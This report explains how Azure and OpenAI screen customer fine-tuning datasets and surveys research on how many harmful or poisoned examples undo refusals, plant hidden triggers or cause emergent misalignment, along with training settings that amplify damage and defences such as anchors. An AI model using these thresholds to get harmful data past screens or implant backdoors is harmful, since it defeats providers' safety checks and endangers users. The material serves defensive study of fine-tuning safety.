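# Screening customer fine-tuning datasets for harmful content before training begins

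## What a fine-tuning service is and what screening the data means

A fine-tuning service lets a customer adapt a provider's language model without holding a copy of it. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains its model further on them, and the provider hosts the result for the customer to use over the internet. Customers do this to fix a model's output format, to teach it a specialist subject, or to get a small, cheap model to imitate a larger one. Screening means that the provider checks the file before training begins. Providers screen because a customer's examples can undo the earlier training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, sometimes without the customer intending it.

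The file itself is simple. In the format that OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets out for customers, each line holds one example: a prompt of the sort the customer expects to receive, and the response the customer would like the model to give. OpenAI accepts files with as few as 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. (The company has closed its service to new users and is winding it down.)

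Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each uploaded response becomes more probable after its prompt. As a formula, training lowers

L(θ) = − average of log p(y | x; θ) over all pairs (x, y) in the dataset

where x is a prompt, y its response, θ the weights, and p(y | x; θ) the probability that the model assigns to that response. Safety appears nowhere in this quantity. A response that explains how to commit a crime and a response that summarises an invoice both lower it in the same way, and the model's older habits survive only as far as the new updates happen to leave them alone.

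One of those older habits is refusing harmful requests, which the model learns in safety training before the provider offers it for fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026) describes the typical training material as a set of harmful prompts paired with refusals. Safety training is therefore often supervised fine-tuning too, with examples chosen by the provider. A customer's job later updates the same weights.

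*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why fine-tuning weakens refusals so much more easily than, say, general knowledge. The study compared a safety-trained model before and after training on 100 harmless examples, measuring at each layer how strongly the model favoured words that open a refusal and words that open a compliant answer. In the original model, the refusal signal became the stronger of the two in the late layers. After the harmless training, the refusal signal still rose, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. Copying the final layer's activations (the internal numbers a model computes while it reads or writes a text) from the original model into the retrained one recovered 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal. Ten examples of refusals were also enough to repair the model. On this account,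 the retrained model still detects that a request is harmful, but the last step from detection to refusal fails.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its general tendency to comply had increased. The experiments in *RefusalGuard* (2026) suggest deeper damage, because the internal directions that carry refusal moved during training. The results may differ because *RefusalGuard* trained on harmful examples in this test, while the other two studies used harmless ones. These measurements come from open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism operates in the largest models.

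### The life of a job

After a customer uploads a dataset, the provider screens it. This usually means running classifiers over the data and rejecting the dataset if they flag too much, according to Youstra and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. If the dataset passes, training runs for some minutes or hours. The provider then tests the trained model, for instance by holding simulated conversations with it and counting harmful replies, and releases it to the customer if the results are acceptable. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes this sequence.

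After release, the provider can keep monitoring the model in use because the model never leaves the provider's machines. Youstra and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. An unmodified model can check the requests and answers, or the fine-tuned model can check its own, which is riskier because it was trained on the customer's data. *Surgery* (2026) points out that keeping the model on its machines also makes the provider responsible, and possibly legally liable, for harmful outputs.

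Of these checks, only screening can stop a job before the provider has used computing power on it and before a dangerous model exists. The later tests start after the model has been created. In a job log that an OpenAI customer posted under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, the line recording a new model comes just before the line marking the start of the safety evaluation. The provider may also have to bear the cost of a late failure. Microsoft, for example, does not charge the customer for a training run if it then refuses to deploy the model.

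Screening the data cannot show how the trained model will behave, because that also depends on the training method. Guo and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from a popular harmless dataset. When training could change all the weights, the share of harmful test requests the model answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they trained on the same examples with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, the share was 2.4%.

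Tests of the finished model can also miss problems. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, found that some deliberately corrupted models look fairly safe on a standard set of harmful questions and misbehave only when the questions match something in the training data. A tester who has not read the data may never ask such a question. To catch such models, they built an auditing agent, a language model with tools that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score. The agent can read the dataset and also question the model as it was before and after training. Most of the paper's results therefore describe more than screening, which has to happen before there is a trained model to question.

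### Four kinds of problem data

The most obvious harmful training examples pair a harmful prompt with an answer that does what it asks. Content classifiers, which are models that score text for categories of harm such as violence or self-harm, are designed to catch these examples. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises early experiments in which a handful of harmful examples led GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 to answer many kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that the training had removed a general restraint rather than taught the models anything new.

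A customer's file may also hold a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. The harmful fraction is the share of examples that are harmful, and the harmful count is their number. Fifty harmful examples make up half of a file of 100 but only 0.5% of a file of 10,000, and a reviewer who reads 100 random lines of the larger file has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. Egler and colleagues found that their agent tended to miss such data when it looked at single lines and did better once other models had summarised the whole file for it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) observes that ordinary measures of task performance may not register the loss of safety, so the customer's own results will not necessarily reveal the problem either.

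Encoded data contains harmful content hidden in a code, so a check that reads each text literally misses it. Youstra and colleagues report that such data has got past both human reviewers and standard content filters.

Safety-degrading data consists of examples that have no harmful content, open or hidden, but still weaken a model's refusals when it is trained on them. Someone can assemble these examples on purpose, and the experiments that Stanford HAI summarises include a successful attempt that moderation tools did not flag. They also occur by accident in datasets that researchers use every day, though the effects in those early tests were usually milder. The file gives a provider little evidence of whether the examples were chosen deliberately, and the difference hardly matters for the finished model, because its refusals are weakened either way.

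A related danger is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave broadly on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none.

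### What a screen can decide

After screening, the service either drops the suspect examples and trains on the rest, rejects the whole file, or sends the case to a person.

Dropping the flagged examples is the gentlest option for the customer, who still gets a model. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for this. They score every example by how far it would push the model towards compliance, and leave out the worst before training. But anything harmful that the screen misses stays in. If the data degrades safety, there may also be no safe subset to keep. Guo and colleagues picked out the 100 harmless examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. A Llama model trained on them still answered 52.7% of harmful test requests, compared with 76.2% for 100 chosen at random.

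Rejecting the file avoids the leftovers but also turns away honest customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft what to do about a job that had failed over violent content. The customer was building a classifier and couldn't remove the violent examples because the classifier needed them for training. In another case, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a file although its own public moderation model had flagged nothing in it, even at a very strict setting. The customer may have been wrong about the data. OpenAI's message gave two possible grounds, too many examples that violated its policies or an attempt to produce outputs that violated them, and a customer checking line by line can test only for the first.

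A person could have resolved Ayala's case quickly by asking what the model was for. But reviewers are slow and expensive, and they have to read data that the customer may regard as confidential. They also do no better than a filter when the harmful content is written in a code they cannot read. Human review makes most sense for files whose scores are too high to accept automatically but too low to reject.

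### How to measure a screen

Most screens give each item a score, and the provider picks the threshold above which the screen flags an item. Suppose 20 of a file's 1,000 examples are harmful, and the screen flags 18 of them and 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

The detection rate, which papers also call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that a check flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even at these rates, most of the 67 flagged examples are harmless. Dropping all 67 would remove 49 good examples and leave 2 harmful ones in the file. Rejecting files by their number of flags is also difficult. A file of 1,000 harmless examples would produce about 50 flags at the same false positive rate, so the threshold would have to fall between 50 and 67. If the file had 5 harmful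 examples instead of 20, the expected total would be about 54, which chance variation would make hard to distinguish from the total for a harmless file.

Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other. AUROC measures the screen's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example file contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one harmful and one harmless item. If the harmful item has the higher score in 18,620 of them, the AUROC is 0.95.

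A screen can have a good AUROC and still work poorly in practice, because a provider with many honest customers can only use thresholds that produce few false positives. When the auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues could only read the training data, its AUROC was 0.849, and it caught 23.1% of the harmful jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. With all its tools, its AUROC fell to 0.811, but it caught 56.2% at the same false positive rate. These rates are for whole jobs, so they are not directly comparable with those of a classifier that scores each example separately. The 1% rate is also a rough estimate, because it represents one false positive in a hundred audits, which covered only five harmless models.

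Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, usually as judged by another language model. It measures the trained model, not the screen. If the provider trained a model on the example file anyway, and that model answered 30 of 200 harmful requests, the rate would be 15%. Researchers use the term even when the damage was accidental. The rate depends on how the tester asks, for the reason Egler and colleagues found, and it can miss emergent misalignment altogether. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests.

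## What providers check before a training job runs

Microsoft and OpenAI both let customers fine-tune OpenAI's models, and they check the customer's file before training and the resulting model afterward. Their public documents list the kinds of harm they look for and describe what happens to a job that fails, but give almost none of the numbers needed to judge the checks. Some of the missing detail appears in error messages that customers have posted in support forums.

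### Microsoft's Azure service

When a customer imports a training file into Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, software scores the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails before training starts and Microsoft doesn't charge for it. Microsoft tells the customer which categories exceeded the level and asks for a corrected file.

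A severity level limits how harmful each piece of text may be, but not how many harmful pieces a file may contain. Read literally, Microsoft's rule would reject a file of any size over one severe example. That would suit a provider worried about a few harmful examples in a large file, but it would require an extremely accurate classifier. If a classifier wrongly flagged just one in 1,000 harmless examples, and its errors were independent, a harmless file of 1,000 examples would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Azure may well tolerate a few flagged examples. The error message that Ayala posted reported 70 violent examples, so Azure counts them, but the message didn't indicate how many Azure would have allowed.

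Azure tests the trained model for the same four categories but applies a different kind of limit. It withholds the model if harmful replies exceed an "acceptable rate", which Microsoft does not define.

Customers cannot adjust either limit. Azure lets approved organisations loosen the filters applied to a model in use, but Microsoft keeps those settings separate from the fine-tuning checks. Ayala's organisation had this approval and its job failed anyway. The message concerned the validation file, a set of examples that a customer holds back to measure how training is going, so Azure stopped the job over text that would not have changed the model's weights. Checking this file still makes some sense, because customers often split one dataset into training and validation files, and violent content in the validation file therefore suggests violent content in the training file.

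Microsoft says it runs the evaluations in private workspaces, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource, and does not store training data as part of them. It keeps only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. This partly addresses concerns about confidential data, but it also means the evaluation process keeps no rejected files that Microsoft could later check for mistakes. To measure its error rates, Microsoft would need its own test files or files volunteered by customers.

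The safety page that sets out these rules lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft's *Transparency note*, which mentions models up to GPT-5.4, says more generally that Microsoft checks both the training data and the outputs of fine-tuned models, with thresholds that customers cannot change. By May 2026, Azure customers could also fine-tune the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini, GPT-5 (in a private preview) and several models with public weights, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 32B. The safety page and the note both concern OpenAI's models, so they do not show whether Llama jobs go through the same check.

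The note warns customers that a fine-tuned model can absorb stereotypes from their data, lose general knowledge, repeat private training text word for word, and become harder to explain. It is a little surprising that weakened refusals are not among the four risks it describes. In its fine-tuning guide, Microsoft advises that ten examples, the minimum for a job, are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. This is reasonable advice for teaching a model a task but a poor guide to safety, because in the early experiments that Stanford HAI summarises, a handful of harmful examples was enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

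Azure also checks training images. Hassan K (2025), in *Training file preprocessing summary*, reported a job that failed because Azure had skipped more than 200 image examples, the maximum it allows. The error message listed 889 files as not being images, 35 as too large, 131 as containing CAPTCHAs, 6 as containing faces and 1 as containing people. Azure therefore drops unsuitable images individually and stops the job only when it has dropped too many. The 138 files flagged for CAPTCHAs, faces or people would not have stopped the job by themselves. Hassan K disputed the findings, saying that the files opened normally and showed engineering documents and equipment.

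That same month, another customer asked Microsoft whether the CAPTCHA threshold had changed. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff replied that OpenAI had "likely" made the detection stricter (Lin, 2025, *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*). The moderator was evidently guessing, and attributed the rule to OpenAI even though Microsoft runs the service.

Azure may run checks that neither of Microsoft's safety documents mentions. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a set of instructions for coding agents that appears to be a copy of Microsoft's own, warns that Azure may reject prompts that ask a model to write out its reasoning, because it treats them as attempts to extract that reasoning. The warning applies to reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model using a grader's scores of its answers instead of example responses. This is weak evidence because the text's origin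 is uncertain. If the warning is correct, the data check also protects Microsoft's and OpenAI's commercial interests, and it may reject files that contain nothing harmful.

### OpenAI's checks since 2023

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it screened training data with two systems to preserve the original model's safety features, according to its *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. One was its Moderation API, a content classifier that outside developers can also use, and the other was a moderation system powered by GPT-4. The second is a language-model judge, meaning a general model that assesses text against written rules. This approach assumed that a model loses its safety features by training on unsafe examples. Safety-degrading data breaks that assumption because it contains no unsafe content for either system to find.

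The safety section of OpenAI's current guide instead describes tests of the trained model, which OpenAI runs after a job finishes. The tests cover 13 categories: violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment, statements of intent to self-harm, instructions for self-harm, advice on illegal acts, propaganda, two grades of sensitive data, and a catch-all for other advice that violates OpenAI's policies. This list is much broader than Azure's four categories, but some of its definitions are circular. The guide defines "propaganda" as praise or help for an ideology that violates OpenAI's policies, and it does not name the ideologies. Neither company lists insecure code, which Betley and colleagues used to produce broad misalignment in GPT-4o.

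Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from being deployed if too many test examples in any category fail. The customer can look up which categories caused the failure. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company checks all fine-tuned models for safety.

The file check also continues, and customers still have files rejected. In its standard rejection message, OpenAI cites "too many examples" that violate its policies, which implies that it tolerates some, but it doesn't give the number or the category. Customers therefore learn less about why a file failed than about why a trained model failed, even though the file is easier for them to correct.

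Tests of the finished model have also had problems. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, posted in 2026, a customer described three jobs on two base models that trained successfully but then stalled because OpenAI's evaluation crashed. The customer did not know whether the models were usable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reran a job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and the new model failed. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the test was faulty rather than that the model was dangerous.

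OpenAI is closing the self-serve version of the service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to create jobs. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which will be soon for many customers. OpenAI currently offers supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. It plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last fine-tuning jobs. Customers who still want to fine-tune a hosted OpenAI model may turn to Azure, where they could use only files that pass Microsoft's check.

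### Files that customers say the checks wrongly rejected

The most common complaint in these forum posts is that OpenAI refused a file even though its own public moderation tool had flagged little or nothing in it. The customer who posted *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* ran every example through the tool before uploading. (The post first says that the tool flagged none of them, and later that it flagged hardly any.) In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool had flagged, and OpenAI still refused the rest. Another managed to train on examples that the tool had flagged. Passing the tool evidently doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will accept a file, and it isn't strictly required. OpenAI's support staff still recommended using the tool to check data before submission, according to a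 reply that a customer quoted in the same thread.

The 2023 announcement suggests an explanation. Customers can run the classifier themselves, but not the second system, which is built on GPT-4. If OpenAI still uses a similar system, a file could pass the first check and fail the second. The check also seems to vary with the model being trained. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had a file that OpenAI accepted for GPT-3.5 but refused for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. The researcher who started the other thread had the same experience when moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini. A stricter rule for more capable models would make sense, since those models can do more harm once they stop refusing harmful requests.

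*Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* describes a customer who started two jobs at the same time with the same data, except that one file labelled its standing instructions as coming from the "system" and the other from the "developer". OpenAI blocked one job, and the other ran to completion. The label may have made the difference, or the check may involve some randomness, as language-model judges often do, and the file was close to the threshold for blocking. A single pair of jobs can't show which explanation is right.

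Many of the people complaining were building classifiers. The researcher in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* wanted to classify political statements, some of them crude. OpenAI refused that dataset and then a second one, a public collection of tweets that other researchers use as a benchmark. Deleting the offending examples would have made the new model impossible to compare with the earlier one. Another person in the thread could not train a model on moderation examples, which have to include the content a moderator should catch. Ayala's dataset on Azure included violent examples for a similar reason.

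In data like this, the harmful text is usually in the prompt, and the response is only a label. Learning to label a threat is very different from learning to write one. A check that scores the whole example as a single block of text cannot distinguish the two, but one that evaluates the response in light of the prompt might. The complaints suggest that the checks were reacting to the subject matter, which is a poor guide to what the model would have learned. They do not prove that these files were safe to train on, because harmless examples can weaken refusals too.

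Customers' own tests can also be unreliable. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described using OpenAI's tool to filter a dataset that included film and television dialogue. Azure then rejected the remaining data for violence. Cohen's posted script sets a very strict threshold of 0.001 but never uses it. The script removes only conversations that the tool flags at its ordinary setting, so the filtering was much weaker than it looked. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* also reported a threshold of 0.001 but posted no code, and could have made the same mistake. Azure also runs its own check with its own limits, so there was little reason to expect OpenAI's tool to predict the result.

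Nearly all these customers wanted to know which lines had failed. Azure's error message has a place for line numbers, but it is empty in both Cohen's and Ayala's posts. Cohen complained that the service did not identify the rows. One customer in the OpenAI thread asked how anyone could find a single objectionable political comment among 1,000 examples, and several resorted to trial and error.

A provider has some reason not to tell customers which lines of a dataset failed screening, because a hostile customer could use that information to find weaknesses in the check. But an honest customer with one bad line can lose the whole project because they don't know which line to fix. Giving line numbers only to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked would prevent most of these losses.

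Customers can also ask for an exemption, though it is unclear how well this works. Hassan K recalled Microsoft saying at its Ignite conference that customers who needed a check disabled should contact the support team. An OpenAI customer in the political-speech thread requested an exemption for a dataset, as online support had recommended, and had heard nothing almost three weeks later.

### Figures that the two companies do not give

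Microsoft and OpenAI give no numerical thresholds for harmful text in their safety documentation. Microsoft does not state what severity level fails a file or what rate of harmful replies fails a model, and OpenAI does not state how many violations are "too many" in either check. The limit of 200 skipped image examples, which appeared in an error message, is a rare exception. The documents also omit detection rates, false positive rates and the share of files each company rejects.

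Forum posts cannot show how well a check works, because customers post when they think a provider has wronged them. Someone who deliberately submits a harmful file has no reason to complain if it is rejected and would want to keep quiet if it passes. Even a good check could draw many justified complaints. If 100 of every 100,000 files were harmful, a check that caught 90% of them and wrongly rejected 1% of the others would stop 90 harmful files and 999 harmless ones. About eleven of every twelve rejections would then be mistakes.

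Providers can defend keeping their thresholds secret, because a hostile customer who knew the limit could aim just below it. The case for keeping error rates secret is much weaker. A provider could measure its detection rate on a private collection of harmful files and publish the result by broad type of data, without revealing the files or the threshold. At even less risk, it could publish the share of jobs it rejects and the share of those rejections it reverses on appeal. Without such figures, anyone comparing detection rates with the amount of data that breaks safety training has to rely on rates that researchers have measured on checks they could run themselves.

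## How much harmful data it takes to break safety training

In 2023, ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and the training cost less than $0.20. Studies of newer models have also found that small amounts of harmful data are dangerous, but how much it takes depends on the model and how the provider trains it. In one set-up, 50 harmful examples in a file of 1,000 did nearly as much damage as 300, while in another, 100 did fairly little. Some files weaken refusals without containing any harmful examples.

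### The 2023 experiments

The ten-example result comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, whose experiments Stanford HAI later summarised. The researchers took 10, 50 or 100 harmful prompts and responses from a public dataset and checked by hand that each was harmful. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Llama 2 7B Chat directly, making five passes over the data. (In one pass, or epoch, a model trains on every example once.)

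They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions that did not overlap with the training data, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The attack success rates below count only responses rated 5.

| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
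| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Using more than ten harmful examples did almost no further damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, so ten is an upper bound on the number needed, and five might have been enough. Ten examples did less damage to Llama 2, but all ten fit into a single batch, so that run updated the model's weights only five times.

These files contained very few examples, but all of them were harmful. A provider that read even one line at random would have seen the problem. Files that mix harmful and harmless examples are harder to screen, and most later experiments use them.

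### Mixed files and newer models

Studies usually mix harmful examples into data for an ordinary task, keep the dataset at 1,000 examples and vary the harmful fraction. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, used the task of labelling text as positive or negative. They trained three open models with LoRA for 20 passes, sent each one 1,000 unseen harmful prompts, and judged the responses with a content classifier. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, mixed harmful examples into school maths problems and trained Llama 3 8B on them, after giving it their own safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, used the same labelling task as Lu and colleagues to test Qwen3.5 4B, the newest model in these studies.

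The table gives attack success rates, which these papers call harmful scores, after ordinary fine-tuning with no special defence.

| Study | Model | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 20–25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | – | 66.5 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 70.5 | – |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 67.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 74.3 | – |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 1.1 7B | – | 58.1 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 70.6 | – |
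| Ham and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | – | 16.2 | – | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen3.5 4B | – | 42.5 | 43.7 | 51.6 | – | 54.6 |

The three models in *Safety Anchor* lost most of their refusals when 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Six times as many harmful examples raised Qwen2.5's harmfulness score by only four more points. The threshold in that set-up must be below 5%, but the experiment does not show where. The size of the fall in refusals is also a little uncertain, because none of these results includes scores from before fine-tuning, though those were probably low. A defence in the same paper, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour on harmful prompts, held Qwen2.5's score between 5.4% and 6.5% at every harmful fraction.

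Llama 3's safety declined much more gradually in the maths experiment. At 10% harmful data it answered 16.2% of harmful requests, while Llama 3.1 answered 67.8% in the other study. The two experiments differ in task, model version and safety training, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

The smaller rise in Qwen3.5 is not evidence that newer models better resist harmful fine-tuning data.

 

The model already answered 35.0% of harmful requests before it saw any customer data, so it had less safety to lose. The safety training in this study was weak. It made the two larger models tested, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer more harmful requests than before. Entesari and Fazlyab also used gentler fine-tuning, applying LoRA to fewer parts of the model. Results varied by about four percentage points between repeated runs, which is more than the difference between the results at 5% and 10%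 harmful data.

### Harmful count or harmful fraction

When every file has 1,000 examples, the number and the fraction of harmful examples rise together, so their effects can't be separated. A file with 5% harmful data has 50 harmful examples, five times as many as Qi and colleagues needed. In a file of 100,000, those 50 examples would be nearly harmless if the fraction decides the outcome, but about as dangerous as in a file of 1,000 if the number does.

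Ham and colleagues held the harmful fraction at 10% while increasing the fine-tuning file from 1,000 examples to 2,500. The attack success rate rose from 16.2% to 63.2%, so the harmful fraction alone cannot explain the result. The rise could have come from the increase in harmful examples, from 100 to 250, or from more training overall if the number of passes over the data stayed the same.

Few results cover files with less than 5% harmful data. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports that disguised harmful data still weakened safety when it made up 1% of a file. The experiments in the table above that used openly harmful examples all tested proportions of 5% or higher.

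There is much better evidence on how many harmful examples it takes to plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that switches on a behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Researchers call the examples that teach this behaviour poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) first studied pre-training. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

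They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same pattern held when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, though it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. In a version where the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in German, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples for every file size, which is less than 0.1% of the data in the largest file.

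For Llama, Souly and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the file and β the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and the size of the file stops mattering. On this curve, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 and about 34 in a file of 100,000. The curves are a better guide to the trend than to exact counts. The matching formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo puts 80% success in the German test at 32 to 37 examples, well below the 50 to 90 that the actual runs needed.

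Training a model to comply with harmful requests only when a hidden trigger is present differs from making it stop refusing in general. One of the Llama models, trained on 100 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000, answered 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of them without it. Ordinary clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo its effect. A general loss of refusals has no such protection, and examples of refusals in the same file can counteract it. The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed to implant a trigger may therefore not apply to a general loss of refusals, but it is still a good reason not to treat a low harmful fraction as proof that a large file is safe.

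Clean data can even make a trigger stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on files of 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The triggered behaviour, which was harmless in this test, never appeared when every example was poisoned, but it appeared in 58.7% of responses when 30% were. They argue that the model needs contrasting examples to learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. The model still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. A provider that trains a test model on the suspicious examples alone could therefore wrongly clear them.

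### Emergent misalignment needs more data

Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a file in which all 6,000 answers contained insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, measured how many of the examples have to be bad. They trained GPT-4o on files of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers, and tested it on 44 unrelated questions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500) gave subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code it took 75% (4,500).

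These amounts are far larger than the ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. One likely reason is that the correct answers in these files contradict the bad ones, whereas maths problems or sentiment labels do not teach a model to refuse anything. The thresholds also depend on the test. Wang and colleagues counted only responses that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts, a stricter standard than the one Betley and colleagues used. They warn that 25% is not a lower bound.

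Wang and colleagues found that the model changed internally before misalignment tests detected a problem. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, to identify one feature linked to toxic characters in fiction and online text. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the tests still showed 0% misalignment. The damage was easy to reverse, as training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.

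The form of the data also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the features that drive misalignment, and retrieved stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on synthetic prompts and responses derived from the same content did. Customers of fine-tuning services normally upload prompts and responses, the riskier form.

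### What moves the threshold

Ham and colleagues varied the number of safety examples a model was trained on before it was fine-tuned on the customer's file. With 10% harmful data in the file, the attack success rate was 48.1% after 1,000 safety examples, 22.8% after 5,000 and 16.2% after 10,000. With 50% harmful data, the benefit of extra safety training mostly disappeared, and the rates were 79.8%, 71.1% and 71.3%. More safety training can therefore help a model withstand some of the harmful examples that a screen misses, but it does not replace screening.

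The number of training passes made little difference when Qi and colleagues used 100 openly harmful examples, but a large difference when they used ten examples with no openly harmful content. With those ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Repetition seems to make up for scarce or weak data. This may also help explain the high rates in *Safety Anchor*, where the model saw each harmful example 20 times.

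The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues raised OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 in the German test, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage even with harmless data. A provider can limit these settings, but the model will probably then learn more slowly from good examples too.

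Adding refusals to a fine-tuning file protects safety training much more than adding ordinary task data. Qi and colleagues added refusals to their 100 harmful examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. Even the lowest rate was more than ten times the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

The effect of harmful data also depends on when the model gets its safety training. Ham and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training and trained it on 1,000 safety examples and the customer's file together. With 30% harmful data, it answered 4.3% of harmful requests, compared with 78.2% for a model trained on the same safety examples first and the customer's file afterwards.

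**Defences during training.** The defence in *Safety Anchor* works by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Before training, the provider records the model's final-layer activations on a few harmful prompts, which the paper calls anchors. Training then lowers

L(θ) + λ × average of ‖h(x′; θ) − h(x′; θ₀)‖²

where L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, x′ an anchor prompt, h the final-layer activations, θ₀ the original weights and λ the strength of the penalty. The model can learn the customer's task, but it pays a price whenever its internal response to the anchors drifts.

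Lu and colleagues used eight anchors in their main tests, but a single anchor cut Llama 3.1's attack success rate from 67.8% to about 6%. Accuracy on the customer's task barely changed. The defence may work less well against other kinds of harm, because the anchors, the harmful training examples and the test prompts all came from the same dataset.

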